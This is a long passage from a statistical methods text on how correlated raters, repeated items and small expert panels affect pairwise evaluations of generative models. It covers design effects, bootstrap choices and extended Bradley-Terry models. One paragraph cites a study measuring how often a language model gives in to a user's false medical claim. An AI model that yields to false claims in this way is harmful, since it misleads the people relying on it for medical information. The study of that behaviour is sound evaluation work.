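A rater applies much the same criteria to every pair. If a physician dislikes hedged answers, a system that hedges will repeatedly lose with that physician. Raters also remember items, so a radiologist who once decided that an image was fake will probably reject it when it appears in another pair. Criteria drift as raters tire or get used to the material, which makes judgements from the same hour more alike than judgements from different days.

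The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per rater. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater, each scored 1 if generator A wins and 0 if generator B wins. It is 0 if the raters differ only by chance, and 1 if some raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the number of independent judgements that would give the same precision.

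Suppose six raters each judge 120 pairs of outputs from A and B, A wins 60% of the 720 comparisons, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 119 × 0.05, or 6.95, so the 720 judgements hold about as much information as 104 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the win rate grows from 3.6 percentage points to 9.4. The result depends heavily on ρ, and 0.05 is only an illustration.

| ρ | Spread of raters' own win rates for A | Equivalent independent judgements | 95% margin |
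|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 720 | ±3.6 points |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 329 | ±5.3 points |
| 0.05 | 11 points | 104 | ±9.4 points |
| 0.10 | 15 points | 56 | ±12.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation, across raters, of how often each would choose A in the long run. At a ρ of 0.05, it would be quite ordinary for one rater to choose A 49% of the time and another 71%. Even a correlation this small therefore removes most of the information in the data.

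More judgements from the same six people would add little. One rater can count for at most 1/ρ independent judgements, so the panel's total approaches 6/ρ as m grows. That limit is 120 here, and the panel has already reached 104. In the study of simulated depositions, three lawyers chose the real testimony in 20%, 29% and 90% of pairs. Those rates imply a ρ above 0.5, though three people give only a rough estimate. At that ρ, each lawyer would count for fewer than two independent judgements, however many exchanges they read.

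The formula applies to a simple average such as a win rate, when raters make about the same number of judgements and any two judgements by one rater are equally correlated. Drift violates the equal-correlation condition. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that the design effect is an approximation for the variance, so using the reduced count in an exact probability calculation gives only a rough answer. In a Bradley-Terry fit with several generators, each difference between scores has its own design effect.

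Only rater habits that favour one generator matter here. A tendency to pick the left-hand image adds noise, but it does not make a rater's votes for A correlated if the researcher has randomised the sides. The correction is also unnecessary if nobody intends to generalise beyond the panel, as when a hospital wants to know which software its own six radiologists prefer and has asked all six.

### When a few people cast many of the votes

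People who vote on public sites seldom cast equal numbers of votes. MedArena, the medical version of Chatbot Arena, collected 1,571 preferences. In a chart of votes per person for 305 clinicians, most cast a few votes and a small group cast many. Wu and colleagues elsewhere give the number of clinicians who voted as 357 and do not explain the difference.

When people cast unequal numbers of votes, using the average number per person as m understates the design effect. Instead, m should be the sum of each person's squared vote count divided by the total number of votes, which gives frequent voters more weight. Suppose 285 clinicians cast 3 votes each and another 20 cast 36 each. The total is 1,575 votes, close to MedArena's, and the average is about 5 per clinician. But the 20 frequent voters supply 46% of the votes, and the weighted m is 18. At a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.9, compared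 with 1.2 if everyone had voted equally often. Even so, this group holds much more information than six physicians who cast the same total number of votes.

### Many votes on one item

Votes can also cluster by item. In *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests AI judges of serial drama, five people judged the same 96 pairs of scripts. *DramaGrow* treats the 480 judgements as correlated observations of 96 pairs, because a good script tends to win all five votes.

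A large crowd does not remove this kind of dependence. In the yellow giraffe study, Stable Diffusion beat DALL-E 3 on plausibility in about 51.2% of roughly 117,000 votes. If the votes were independent, that share would be more than eight standard errors from an even split. But the votes covered only 282 prompts, about 416 votes each. If votes on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 22, and the 117,000 votes would hold as much information as about 5,400 independent votes. The lead would then be less than two standard errors, so a different set of prompts could plausibly have reversed it.

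Chatbot Arena largely avoids this problem because visitors write their own prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that grouping the votes by prompt left their variance almost unchanged. That check did not group votes by visitor, so it does not show how much the habits of frequent voters matter.

All six MedSonor physicians judged a common set of 18 comparisons, and each judged another 102 that nobody else saw. That makes 630 different comparisons, exactly enough to match all seven systems against one another on each of the 30 medical cases. Dividing the work this way leaves only the 18 shared comparisons for measuring how far the physicians agree. Agreement was 59.6%, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 73.8%, which is too wide to tell much from it about whether they share a scale.

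### Experts who make the same mistakes

When several experts judge the same item, the value of each extra opinion depends on how strongly their errors are correlated:

effective panel size = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k experts provides as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent experts, where r is the correlation between two experts' errors on the same item. If r is 0.3, six experts are equivalent to 2.4 independent ones, and twelve are equivalent to 2.8. Adding more experts cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

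The ceiling follows from the variance of the panel's average error. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average has variance

σ² × ((1 − r)/k + r)

Adding experts to the panel shrinks the first term, which comes from mistakes they make separately, but doesn't change the second, which comes from mistakes they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution and found that correlation can make the value of each additional source fall very rapidly.

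*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses both corrections in one calculation. Two people checked an AI judge's verdicts on whether a language model had given in to a user's false medical claim. A single checker would have needed about 173 independent verdicts. Each medical question supplied 48 verdicts, which gave a design effect of 3.35 at an assumed ρ of 0.05. The second checker reduced the requirement by a quarter rather than half, because the calculation assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the two checkers. The study therefore needed about 435 verdicts (173 × 3.35 × 0.75), and it used 480.

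Estimating r is harder than measuring agreement. If two radiologists agree because they both prefer the better scan, their agreement does not reduce the value of their opinions. Only shared errors do, and identifying errors requires knowing the correct answers. Those answers are known in studies where people judge whether images are real or generated. Two people who give the same verdict on such an image are either both right or both wrong, so when their accuracy is close to 50%, the chance-corrected agreement between their verdicts is roughly the correlation between their errors.

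In the study of capsule endoscopy images, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.17 across all eight gastroenterology experts, so on any one image they count as about 3.7 independent judges. Alpha was 0.83 for the two experts from the same institution, so together they count as only about 1.1 independent judges.

Researchers have measured r more often for AI judges, which can label thousands of items with known answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. If the 0.34 held for every pair, even a panel with each judge from a different family would be equivalent to at most about 2.9 independent judges, however large it was.

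These figures do not transfer to human experts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the people whose preferences companies use to train language models. The 0.3 in the example is also an assumption.

Choosing experts with different backgrounds may help less than it seems. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model each judge as weighing several cues, and conclude that the correlation between the cues is central to how strongly judges correlate. For example, if scans with realistic noise usually also have realistic edges, a physicist who looks at the noise and a radiologist who looks at the edges will reach similar verdicts. Both may judge a generated scan realistic when its noise and edges are right but its anatomy is invented.

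Experts who confer before voting act almost as a single judge. Six identical votes after a discussion count as one piece of evidence, although the discussion may well improve the verdict.

### A shared error shifts the result

Errors shared by the whole panel partly cancel over many scans unless they consistently favour one generator. If all six radiologists overlook a flaw in one scan, its generator wins a comparison it should have lost, but on the next scan they may overlook a flaw in the other generator's output. If all six believe that grain is a sign of a real scan, however, a generator that adds grain has an advantage in every comparison. This biases its win rate, and adding more scans makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

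An interval computed from the panel's own votes cannot reveal such a bias, because it measures how far the votes scatter around their average, not how far that average is from the truth. When the lawyers compared legal drafts, the better draft was nearly always the longer one, so any resample of their judgements would have contained nearly the same advantage for length. Yang and colleagues could measure the bias only by rewriting the texts.

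A unanimous panel can also be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges were all wrong on 15% of the 341 items where they were either all right or all wrong.

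People who read a panel's results are unlikely to allow for the correlation between its raters. *Majority rules*, a review of research on how people combine opinions, describes experiments in which participants failed to account for the correlation between their informants. In one of them, some participants had been told that the correlation between the forecasters' errors was about 0.8.

### Votes, items or raters

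Researchers usually compute intervals for Bradley-Terry scores with a bootstrap. They draw a new data set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, refit the model, and do this hundreds or thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores, and its meaning depends on which units they resample.

| What the researcher draws | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|
| Single votes | Chance in individual choices |
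| Items, with all their votes | A different set of items, same raters |
| Raters, with all their votes | A different set of raters, same items |
| Raters and items | Different raters and different items |

Bootstrapping by resampling individual votes understates the uncertainty. With 720 votes from six physicians, each physician supplies close to a sixth of every resample, so the resamples don't capture how results would vary with a different mix of physicians. Wu and colleagues report bootstrapped intervals for MedArena but do not mention resampling clinicians rather than votes.

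*WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) provides enough detail to estimate part of the error. Seven people cast 2,696 votes on 750 pairs of videos from six generators, and three of them cast 83% of the votes. Resampling individual votes gave the ratings margins of error of about 20 points either way. If votes depended only on those ratings, two people would agree on about 56% of pairs. They agreed on 66.9%, presumably because some individual videos were better or worse than their generator's average.

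That excess corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 between votes on the same pair. With an average of 3.6 votes per pair, the design effect is about 1.7, so the 2,696 votes hold about as much information as 1,600 independent votes. This estimate doesn't account for each video appearing in five different pairs, or for any distinct tastes of the three raters who voted most. One of those raters, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. That rater's disagreements with the others were therefore mostly not due to carelessness, though remembering earlier choices may have raised the figure.

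Resampling items is better, but it still treats the raters as fixed. *Video2World* (2026), a test of AI agents that write interactive simulations from videos, has 243 judgements by three raters on 81 comparisons. All three raters agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 comparisons. The bootstrap resamples whole source videos with all their votes, and *Video2World* states that the intervals apply to this group of raters.

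To generalise to other people and other material, researchers have to resample both. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) resamples participants and scenes separately, 10,000 times. It also keeps related images together, such as the upright and upside-down versions of a face, because judgements of the two are unlikely to be independent.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters using 350 conversations that the same 123 people had all labelled for safety. From these labels they simulated a good AI model and a worse one, with 30% of its responses altered at random, and checked whether a statistical test could tell them apart. With 5,000 labels and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when they sampled raters and kept each person's labels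 together, and 0.019 when they ignored who had given which label. In another data set, the same people labelled batches of 20 comments. Allowing for the batches raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures. These were labels of single items rather than comparisons, but the error has the same cause.

### The limits of resampling with few raters

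Resampling raters works poorly when there are very few of them. With three raters there are only ten different resamples, and one draw in nine consists of the same person three times. For a simple win rate, the bootstrap gives only (k − 1)/k of the correct variance between k raters, and it ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The standard small-sample correction widens the interval by a factor of about 1.4 with six raters and 2.7 with three. Models with random effects for raters have the same problem, because they too must estimate the variation between experts from three or six people.

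Resampling both raters and items gives only an approximate variance. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof by the statistician Peter McCullagh that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when the same raters judge the same items. The usual method overestimates it. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), which describes this method for large and uneven tables, puts the excess at twice the variance obtained by resampling single votes and suggests subtracting it. With only three raters, the small number of raters lowers the estimate, so the method cannot be relied on to overestimate the variance.

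The choice of what to treat as the sample can decide whether a result is significant. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own earlier study, in which three fluent Bangla speakers gave 6,960 ratings of emojis that eight language models had chosen to express the emotion in 290 sentences. Of the 28 differences between pairs of models, 19 were significant when the test treated the sentences as the sample, but none were when it treated the raters as the sample. A test on three raters can detect only very consistent differences, so the lack of significance does not show that the models were equal. But leaving out each rater in turn changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another.

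The raters had different preferences. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another did not reliably give higher scores for emojis. Paired comparisons would not remove this disagreement, because it affects some models more than others.

More sentences would not have solved the problem, because the error from such disagreements shrinks only as the number of raters grows. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, but even that may be too few. The models' average ratings differed by less than the raters' conflicting preferences alone would be expected to produce, so by the standard calculation there is no real difference between the models for 27 raters to detect.

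### Two votes at the top of Chatbot Arena

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a ranking depends on a few judgements. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the top model had changed. The search is approximate, so smaller sets may exist.

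| Data | Who judged | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a preview version of GPT-4 lost to Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7b, both far weaker models. Removing these losses was enough to make it swap places with another preview version of GPT-4. Surprising results have the most influence because the fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. If the fit gives GPT-4 a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss leaves it 0.95 wins short of expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

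The result mainly shows that the two versions were almost tied. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. The lead was so narrow that one visitor with two unusual opinions could have decided first place. In a panel of six, one expert may supply 120 of 720 judgements, so the corresponding check is to leave out whole experts. *DramaGrow* does this for its five raters, repeating its analysis with every subset of four or three.

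MT-bench looks far more robust. Huang and colleagues describe its 58 judges, mostly graduate students, as expert-level, and suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions are the likely reasons. But the benchmark differs from Chatbot Arena in too many ways to attribute its robustness to expertise. Its 80 questions were written to separate models on skills such as mathematics and reasoning, while visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like, including requests for poems and film recommendations. Even when an AI judged the MT-bench answers, changing the winner took 1.7% of the votes, far more than in any of the public arenas.

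The gaps between models also matter. Huang and colleagues had to remove only 2 Chatbot Arena votes to change the leader. That number rose to 38 after they excluded every contest involving the second-placed model, and to 63 after they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models. Since 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the original total, close rivals explain only part of the difference.

Comparing percentages also exaggerates the contrast. MT-bench has six models, so an average model appears in a third of the comparisons. The Chatbot Arena data include at least 45, so an average model appears in fewer than one in twenty, and most of the 57,477 votes have little effect on which model ranks first.

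Huang and colleagues applied the same check to sports results, which involve no raters. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games (0.015%) changed the top NBA team, while changing the top tennis player required removing 6 of 278 matches (2.2%). The two sports differ about as much as the AI-judged Chatbot Arena and MT-bench data do, so a gap of this size can arise without any difference in rater expertise.

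## Models that allow raters to differ and preferences to cycle

Researchers whose raters disagree, or whose win table contains a cycle, can fit a larger model. Some models add a reliability parameter for each rater, others add a separate scale for each rater or group of raters, and a few drop the assumption of a single ranking. Each addition means more parameters to estimate, which is a serious problem when the panel has six members.

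### Reliability weights

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed Crowd-BT for paid online workers, some of whom answer at random. Crowd-BT keeps one scale but drops the assumption that all raters are equally reliable. Each rater has a reliability η, the probability of reporting the true preference:

P(rater chooses A over B) = η π_A / (π_A + π_B) + (1 − η) π_B / (π_A + π_B)

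When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A rater with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and those choices have no effect on the scale values. A rater with an η of 0 always reports the opposite of the truth, so the model counts that rater's votes for the other item. Fitting the model requires a record of who made each choice and enough choices per rater to estimate η.

Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on 491 documents with known school reading levels. The 624 workers made about 20 comparisons each on average, choosing the harder of two passages. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for Bradley-Terry. The gain was small, probably because most of these workers were reliable.

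The difference was much larger in simulations with bad raters. When the average rater was right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% of pairs correctly if it started by assuming that everyone was reliable, and 89.7% if it started from each rater's score on five pairs with known answers. The two results are nearly opposite because reversing all the scale values and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves every probability unchanged. Two opposite rankings therefore fit the votes equally well, and choosing between them requires outside information.

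Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, replace the reversed vote with a coin flip. In their model, BBQ, a rater makes an informed choice with probability q and otherwise guesses:

P(rater chooses A over B) = q π_A / (π_A + π_B) + (1 − q)/2

Setting q to 2η − 1 turns the Crowd-BT formula into the BBQ formula. BBQ is therefore Crowd-BT limited to raters with an η of at least 0.5, so it can ignore a rater's judgements but cannot reverse them.

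The estimation alternates between two steps. The first calculates, for every choice, the probability γ that it was informed:

γ = qy / (qy + (1 − q)/2)

Here y is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. If a rater has a q of 0.8 and picks an item with a 90% chance of winning, γ is 0.88. If the same rater picks the other item, γ is 0.44. The second step sets each rater's q to the average γ of their choices and updates the strengths much as Zermelo's method does, but weights each choice by its γ. Prior distributions keep both sets of estimates away from extremes. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum.

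Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on several data sets, including a new study of 28 image-compression systems. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and counted how often each method's top-ranked system matched the top system on the official leaderboard of a compression contest.

| Raters | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT (Google's version) | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened for eyesight and display quality | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
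| Unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

BBQ helped greatly with unscreened raters but hardly at all with screened ones. The rest of the ranking barely changed. With unscreened raters, the rank correlation with the leaderboard (Kendall's tau) was 0.843 for BBQ and 0.837 for the plain model. With screened raters, BBQ had the lowest correlation of the three methods, by less than 0.004, although the paper's text puts it second.

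The data set most like an expert panel had five raters, probably the researchers who ran that study. On this data set, the plain model reproduced the full ranking slightly better than BBQ (0.946 against 0.936), and both found the same winner in every resample. Two further points weaken the comparison with Crowd-BT. Aczel and colleagues used Google's implementation, which they describe as simplified. The paper also discloses that two of them worked for Mabyduck, which sells evaluations based on such models and paid for the image study.

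### When the best rater disagrees with the panel

Aczel and colleagues report that raters' estimated quality correlates with their agreement with the final ranking, at 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones. They take this as a good sign, but the model estimates quality from agreement, so such a correlation would appear even if the consensus were wrong.

Suppose six radiologists compare reconstructed scans from programs A and B, and each judges the same number of pairs. Five prefer A's smoother pictures and choose them 80% of the time. The sixth, a specialist in bone injuries, notices that A erases hairline fractures and chooses B 90% of the time. Leaving aside priors and penalties, the three models give these estimates:

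| Model | Estimated chance that A beats B |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68% |
| BBQ | At least 80% |
| Crowd-BT | At least 90% |

BBQ gives the specialist a q of zero and uses only the other five raters' votes. Crowd-BT does worse: it classifies the specialist as reliably wrong and converts the specialist's votes against A into votes for A, so the warning about fractures raises A's score. The opposite solution, in which the specialist is right and the other five are usually wrong, fits the votes exactly as well.

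A real specialist would probably agree with colleagues on most scans and disagree only on those with a fracture. The estimated q would then fall less, but each dissenting vote would still count for less than an agreeing one, as the γ values of 0.44 and 0.88 show. A model with a single reliability per rater also cannot represent a rater who is average on most scans but much better than average on fractures.

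Known-answer pairs would prevent this if the answers come from outside the panel. The researcher could include scans with fractures that surgeons later confirmed, or add a fatal flaw to one scan of a pair. An obvious difference in sharpness would not help, because all six radiologists would judge it correctly. The known answers should also stay fixed throughout the fit. Chen and colleagues use them to set the starting values of η, and fitting to the votes may then move the estimates back towards the consensus.

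For studies that have no expert to supply answers, Chen and colleagues suggest treating the answer to a pair as known if more than ten raters judged it and at least 90% agreed. That may catch people who click at random, but it would count the specialist as wrong on the pairs that matter. If no outside answers exist, it is safer to weight a panel of qualified raters equally, and if one of them keeps dissenting, it is worth looking at the outputs again.

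### A scale for each rater

A random-effects model treats the specialist as different rather than unreliable. Cattelan reviews several versions. In one that the psychometrician Ulf Böckenholt published in 2001, rater r has a personal value for item i:

s_ri = s_i + U_ri

The shared value s_i is the average across raters, and U_ri is the rater's departure from it. The departures follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and those for different items may be correlated. A rater who dislikes film grain, for example, would have negative departures for all grainy images. Böckenholt's model can also include known rater characteristics, such as the languages the students in the Vienna survey spoke. Given a rater's personal values, each choice follows Bradley-Terry.

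Giving each rater r a separate value U_ri for each item i drops the assumption of a shared scale and part of the assumption of independence. The same U_ri enters every comparison that rater r makes with item i, so those choices are correlated in the model. Its margins of error can therefore be wider than those of a model that treats the choices as independent.

The scale values also mean something different. Suppose that, in the Thurstone form of the model, A's lead over B averages 1 across raters, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise in a single comparison also has a standard deviation of 1. A typical rater then chooses A 84% of the time, but the whole group chooses A only 76% of the time, because about one rater in six leans towards B. A plain model fitted to the same votes would give the smaller lead that corresponds to 76%. Scores from the two models are therefore not comparable,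 even when the data are identical.

Studies of generators often need a term for the individual output as well:

value = generator's score + rater's departure for that generator + output's departure

The last term accounts for individual bad images, such as one with a malformed hand, which will lose with almost every rater. Without it, a generator that happened to supply three bad images would look reliably worse. Cattelan mentions such item effects in models of sports results, where they link the results of all the matches that one team plays.

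Fitting these terms requires each rater to judge each generator several times and each output to appear in several comparisons. The calculation is also harder because it has to average over all the values that the unseen departures might take. For a small panel, the number of unknowns is a bigger obstacle. With six generators, the full model has five differences between scores and 15 variances and covariances of the departures, and six raters are too few to estimate those 15. Assuming that the departures are uncorrelated and equally variable reduces the 15 to one, but the researcher still has to estimate it from six people.

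### Camps of raters

A normal distribution of tastes has most people near the middle. If the panel consists of two camps, a mixture model fits better. It gives each camp its own scale:

P(A beats B) = w₁ P₁(A beats B) + w₂ P₂(A beats B)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of raters in the two camps, and P₁ and P₂ are ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities. Each additional camp adds another term.

If the researcher knows who cast each vote, the fit again alternates between calculating the probability that each rater belongs to each camp and refitting each camp's scale with the raters weighted by those probabilities. When the camps differ widely, a handful of choices is enough to tell which one a rater probably belongs to. Suppose there are two equally large camps, and one chooses the darker of two screens 90% of the time while the other does so 10% of the time. If a designer picks the darker screen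 in three of four pairs, the odds are 81 to 1 that the designer belongs to the first camp.

Anonymous single votes contain no such clue. If half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, A wins 50% of the votes, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Comparing more items does not always help. In the next table, one camp prefers A to B and B to C, both at odds of 9 to 1, and another camp of the same size has the reverse preferences.

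| Question | Two opposed camps | Everyone indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| B or C? | 50% choose B | 50% choose B |
| A or C? | 50% choose A | 50% choose A |
| Which of the three is best? | A 45%, B 10%, C 45% | 33% each |

All three pairs hide the split, but a choice among three items reveals it. B is everyone's second choice and seldom wins outright.

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of methods for training language models on human preferences, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write that pairwise preferences cannot identify the distribution of preferences among raters who differ, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper in their reference list is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025).

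The original proof uses the same kind of opposed camps. Suppose half the raters hold some set of preferences and the other half hold the exact opposite. If one camp chooses A over B with probability p, the other does so with probability 1 − p, so each option in every pair is chosen 50% of the time overall. Since this works for any set of preferences, many different populations produce the same votes, and recruiting more raters does not help distinguish them.

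The survey doesn't mention that the proof covers only raters who judge one pair each, which matters for expert panels. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairs from the same person are enough to identify that person's preferences, if their model of those preferences is right. The model treats a rater's value for an item as a weighted sum of known features, and the rater has to judge at least as many suitably different pairs as there are features. A language model's answers may have thousands of relevant features, but a study of six generators needs to estimate only five differences per rater. A physician who judges 120 pairs can provide enough comparisons for this, as long as the researchers record which rater made each choice.

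In principle, three-way choices can reveal groups of raters with different preferences even when each person gives only one answer, if the features vary enough and do not depend on who is judging. Chidambaram and colleagues trained models on one choice per simulated user in a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. The practical gain from using triples instead of pairs was modest. Accuracy for the opposed types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%.

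Thurstone's full model allows impressions of different items to be correlated, so that, for example, people who like one grainy image tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that infinitely many sets of averages and correlations give the same pairwise win rates, but that best-of-three choices single out one set.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the average of raters' personal scores. Suppose 60% of raters put A ahead by 2 units of log-odds, and 40% put B ahead by 4. A wins 54% of the votes, but B's average score is 0.4 higher. A Bradley-Terry fit gives A a small lead, which correctly summarises the votes but reverses the order of the average scores.

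Forced choices can also conceal ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what a single win rate can't determine, assuming that a rater with no preference is equally likely to pick either output when forced to choose. If A then wins 70% of the votes, between 0% and 60% of the answers could be hidden ties. The remaining disagreement could be pure inconsistency or a permanent split between raters. A study needs both to show the same rater the same pair again, which measures the permanent part, and to offer a "no preference" option, which measures the ties.

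Saravanan and colleagues confirmed the theory only on simulated data, and applying it requires a fair number of repeated judgements. If six experts each judge one pair twice, the standard error of the share who give the same answer both times can reach 20 percentage points. Researchers with a small panel would have to pool repeats from many pairs, which gives an average level of stable disagreement but does not show which pairs caused it.

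### Models that can represent a cycle

A mixture model can reproduce a majority cycle by giving each group of raters a consistent order, as in the panel of three experts who each had a firm favourite. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures to the choices of language models that had failed their test for a single order. Each component has its own Bradley-Terry scale and guessing probability. The effective number of components, which counts small ones as fractions, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across models and questions. It was 2.6 for crowdsourced human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas.

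They fitted the mixture without knowing which component had produced which choice. Fifty items give 1,225 pairwise win rates, and two components have only 101 parameters, so departures from a single Bradley-Terry scale can reveal a second component if the two are not exact opposites. This is consistent with the proof about anonymous votes. The method assumes that the logistic curve is correct and needs a great many votes. In simulations it recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

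A single rater with a Tversky-style rule needs a different model, because there is only one person to divide into camps. One option is to give every item a position on a plane, with coordinates x and y, as well as a score:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + (x_A y_B − x_B y_A)

With the second bracket, the model can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the three items have equal scores and are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each beats the next with odds of two to one. Cattelan describes a two-dimensional Bradley-Terry model by Causeur and Husson from 2005, and notes that such models give no final ranking. The positions can suggest why a cycle occurs, for instance if one direction on the plane corresponds to anatomy and another to texture. But the fit does not label the directions, and three items are too few to test the model, since it can match any three win rates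 perfectly.

Cattelan also reviews a 2008 model by Tsai and Böckenholt that keeps the ranking. It adds a random term for each item against each rival, so a scan can do unusually well against one competitor without a higher overall score. According to Cattelan, nobody had worked out which restrictions make the general version identifiable. Tsai and Böckenholt avoided the problem by using very few parameters for the extra terms.

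### Splitting a win table

Researchers can also measure how much of a win table a ranking explains without first deciding what caused the rest. The method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2011) divides the table into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that consists of cycles.

Suppose A beats B in 80% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. The log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If scores fully explained these results, each log-odds would be the difference between two scores, and the three would add up to zero. They add up to 2.64. Dividing this sum equally gives each comparison a cyclic part of 0.88, and subtracting it leaves the part that scores can explain.

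| Comparison | Log-odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part | Win rate from the rankable part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 62% |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 49% |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 | 38% |

The rankable parts add up to zero, so they correspond to scores: 0.33 for A, −0.15 for C and −0.18 for B. Each item's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of items. The ranking is therefore A, C, B, although B beat C in 70% of their direct comparisons.

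The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, so each part can be measured by its share of that total. Here the rankable part accounts for 17% and the cyclic part for 83%, so publishing only the ranking would leave out most of the pattern in the table.

With more items, the method uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The remainder is cyclic, and if some pairs are missing, it can include loops of four or more items that do not break down into triads. The method needs closed loops of compared pairs to detect cycles. If one item wins every comparison with another, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers have to shrink such results or use win rates instead.

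Chance also produces a cyclic part when the true preferences have none. If each win rate in the example came from ten independent votes, the cyclic part of 0.88 would have a standard error of about 0.41. An estimate about two standard errors from zero is barely enough to suggest a real cycle, and votes from a few experts are seldom independent. Even if the cycle is real, the split doesn't show whether it came from one person's rule or from pooling the votes of several people who are each consistent.

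The isotonic Bradley-Terry model still gives each item a score but lets the data determine the curve that turns a difference in scores into a win rate. The curve must never fall, and items with equal scores must each win half the time. In the earlier example with two 70% results, the logistic curve forces the third win rate to 84%, whereas an isotonic fit could accept 75% or 95%. Because of the constraints on the curve, the model still implies strong stochastic transitivity and cannot represent a cycle. Estimating the curve also requires many pairs with different score differences, so a panel that compares three generators provides almost no information about its shape.

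### The plain table and separate scales

The simplest alternatives are to publish the win table or to fit a separate Bradley-Terry scale to each rater's judgements. The next table shows how many numbers each approach estimates when six raters compare six generators.

| Approach | Numbers to estimate | Can show conflicting tastes | Can show a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 5 | No | No |
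| Isotonic Bradley-Terry | 5 and a curve | No | No |
| Crowd-BT or BBQ | 11 | Only as unreliability | No |
| Random effects for raters | 6 to 20 | Yes | No |
| Mixture of two camps | 11 | Yes | Sometimes |
| Scores and positions on a plane | 12 | No | Yes |
| Plain win table | 15 | No | Yes |
| Separate scale per rater | 30 | Yes | Yes, from the raters' predicted choices |

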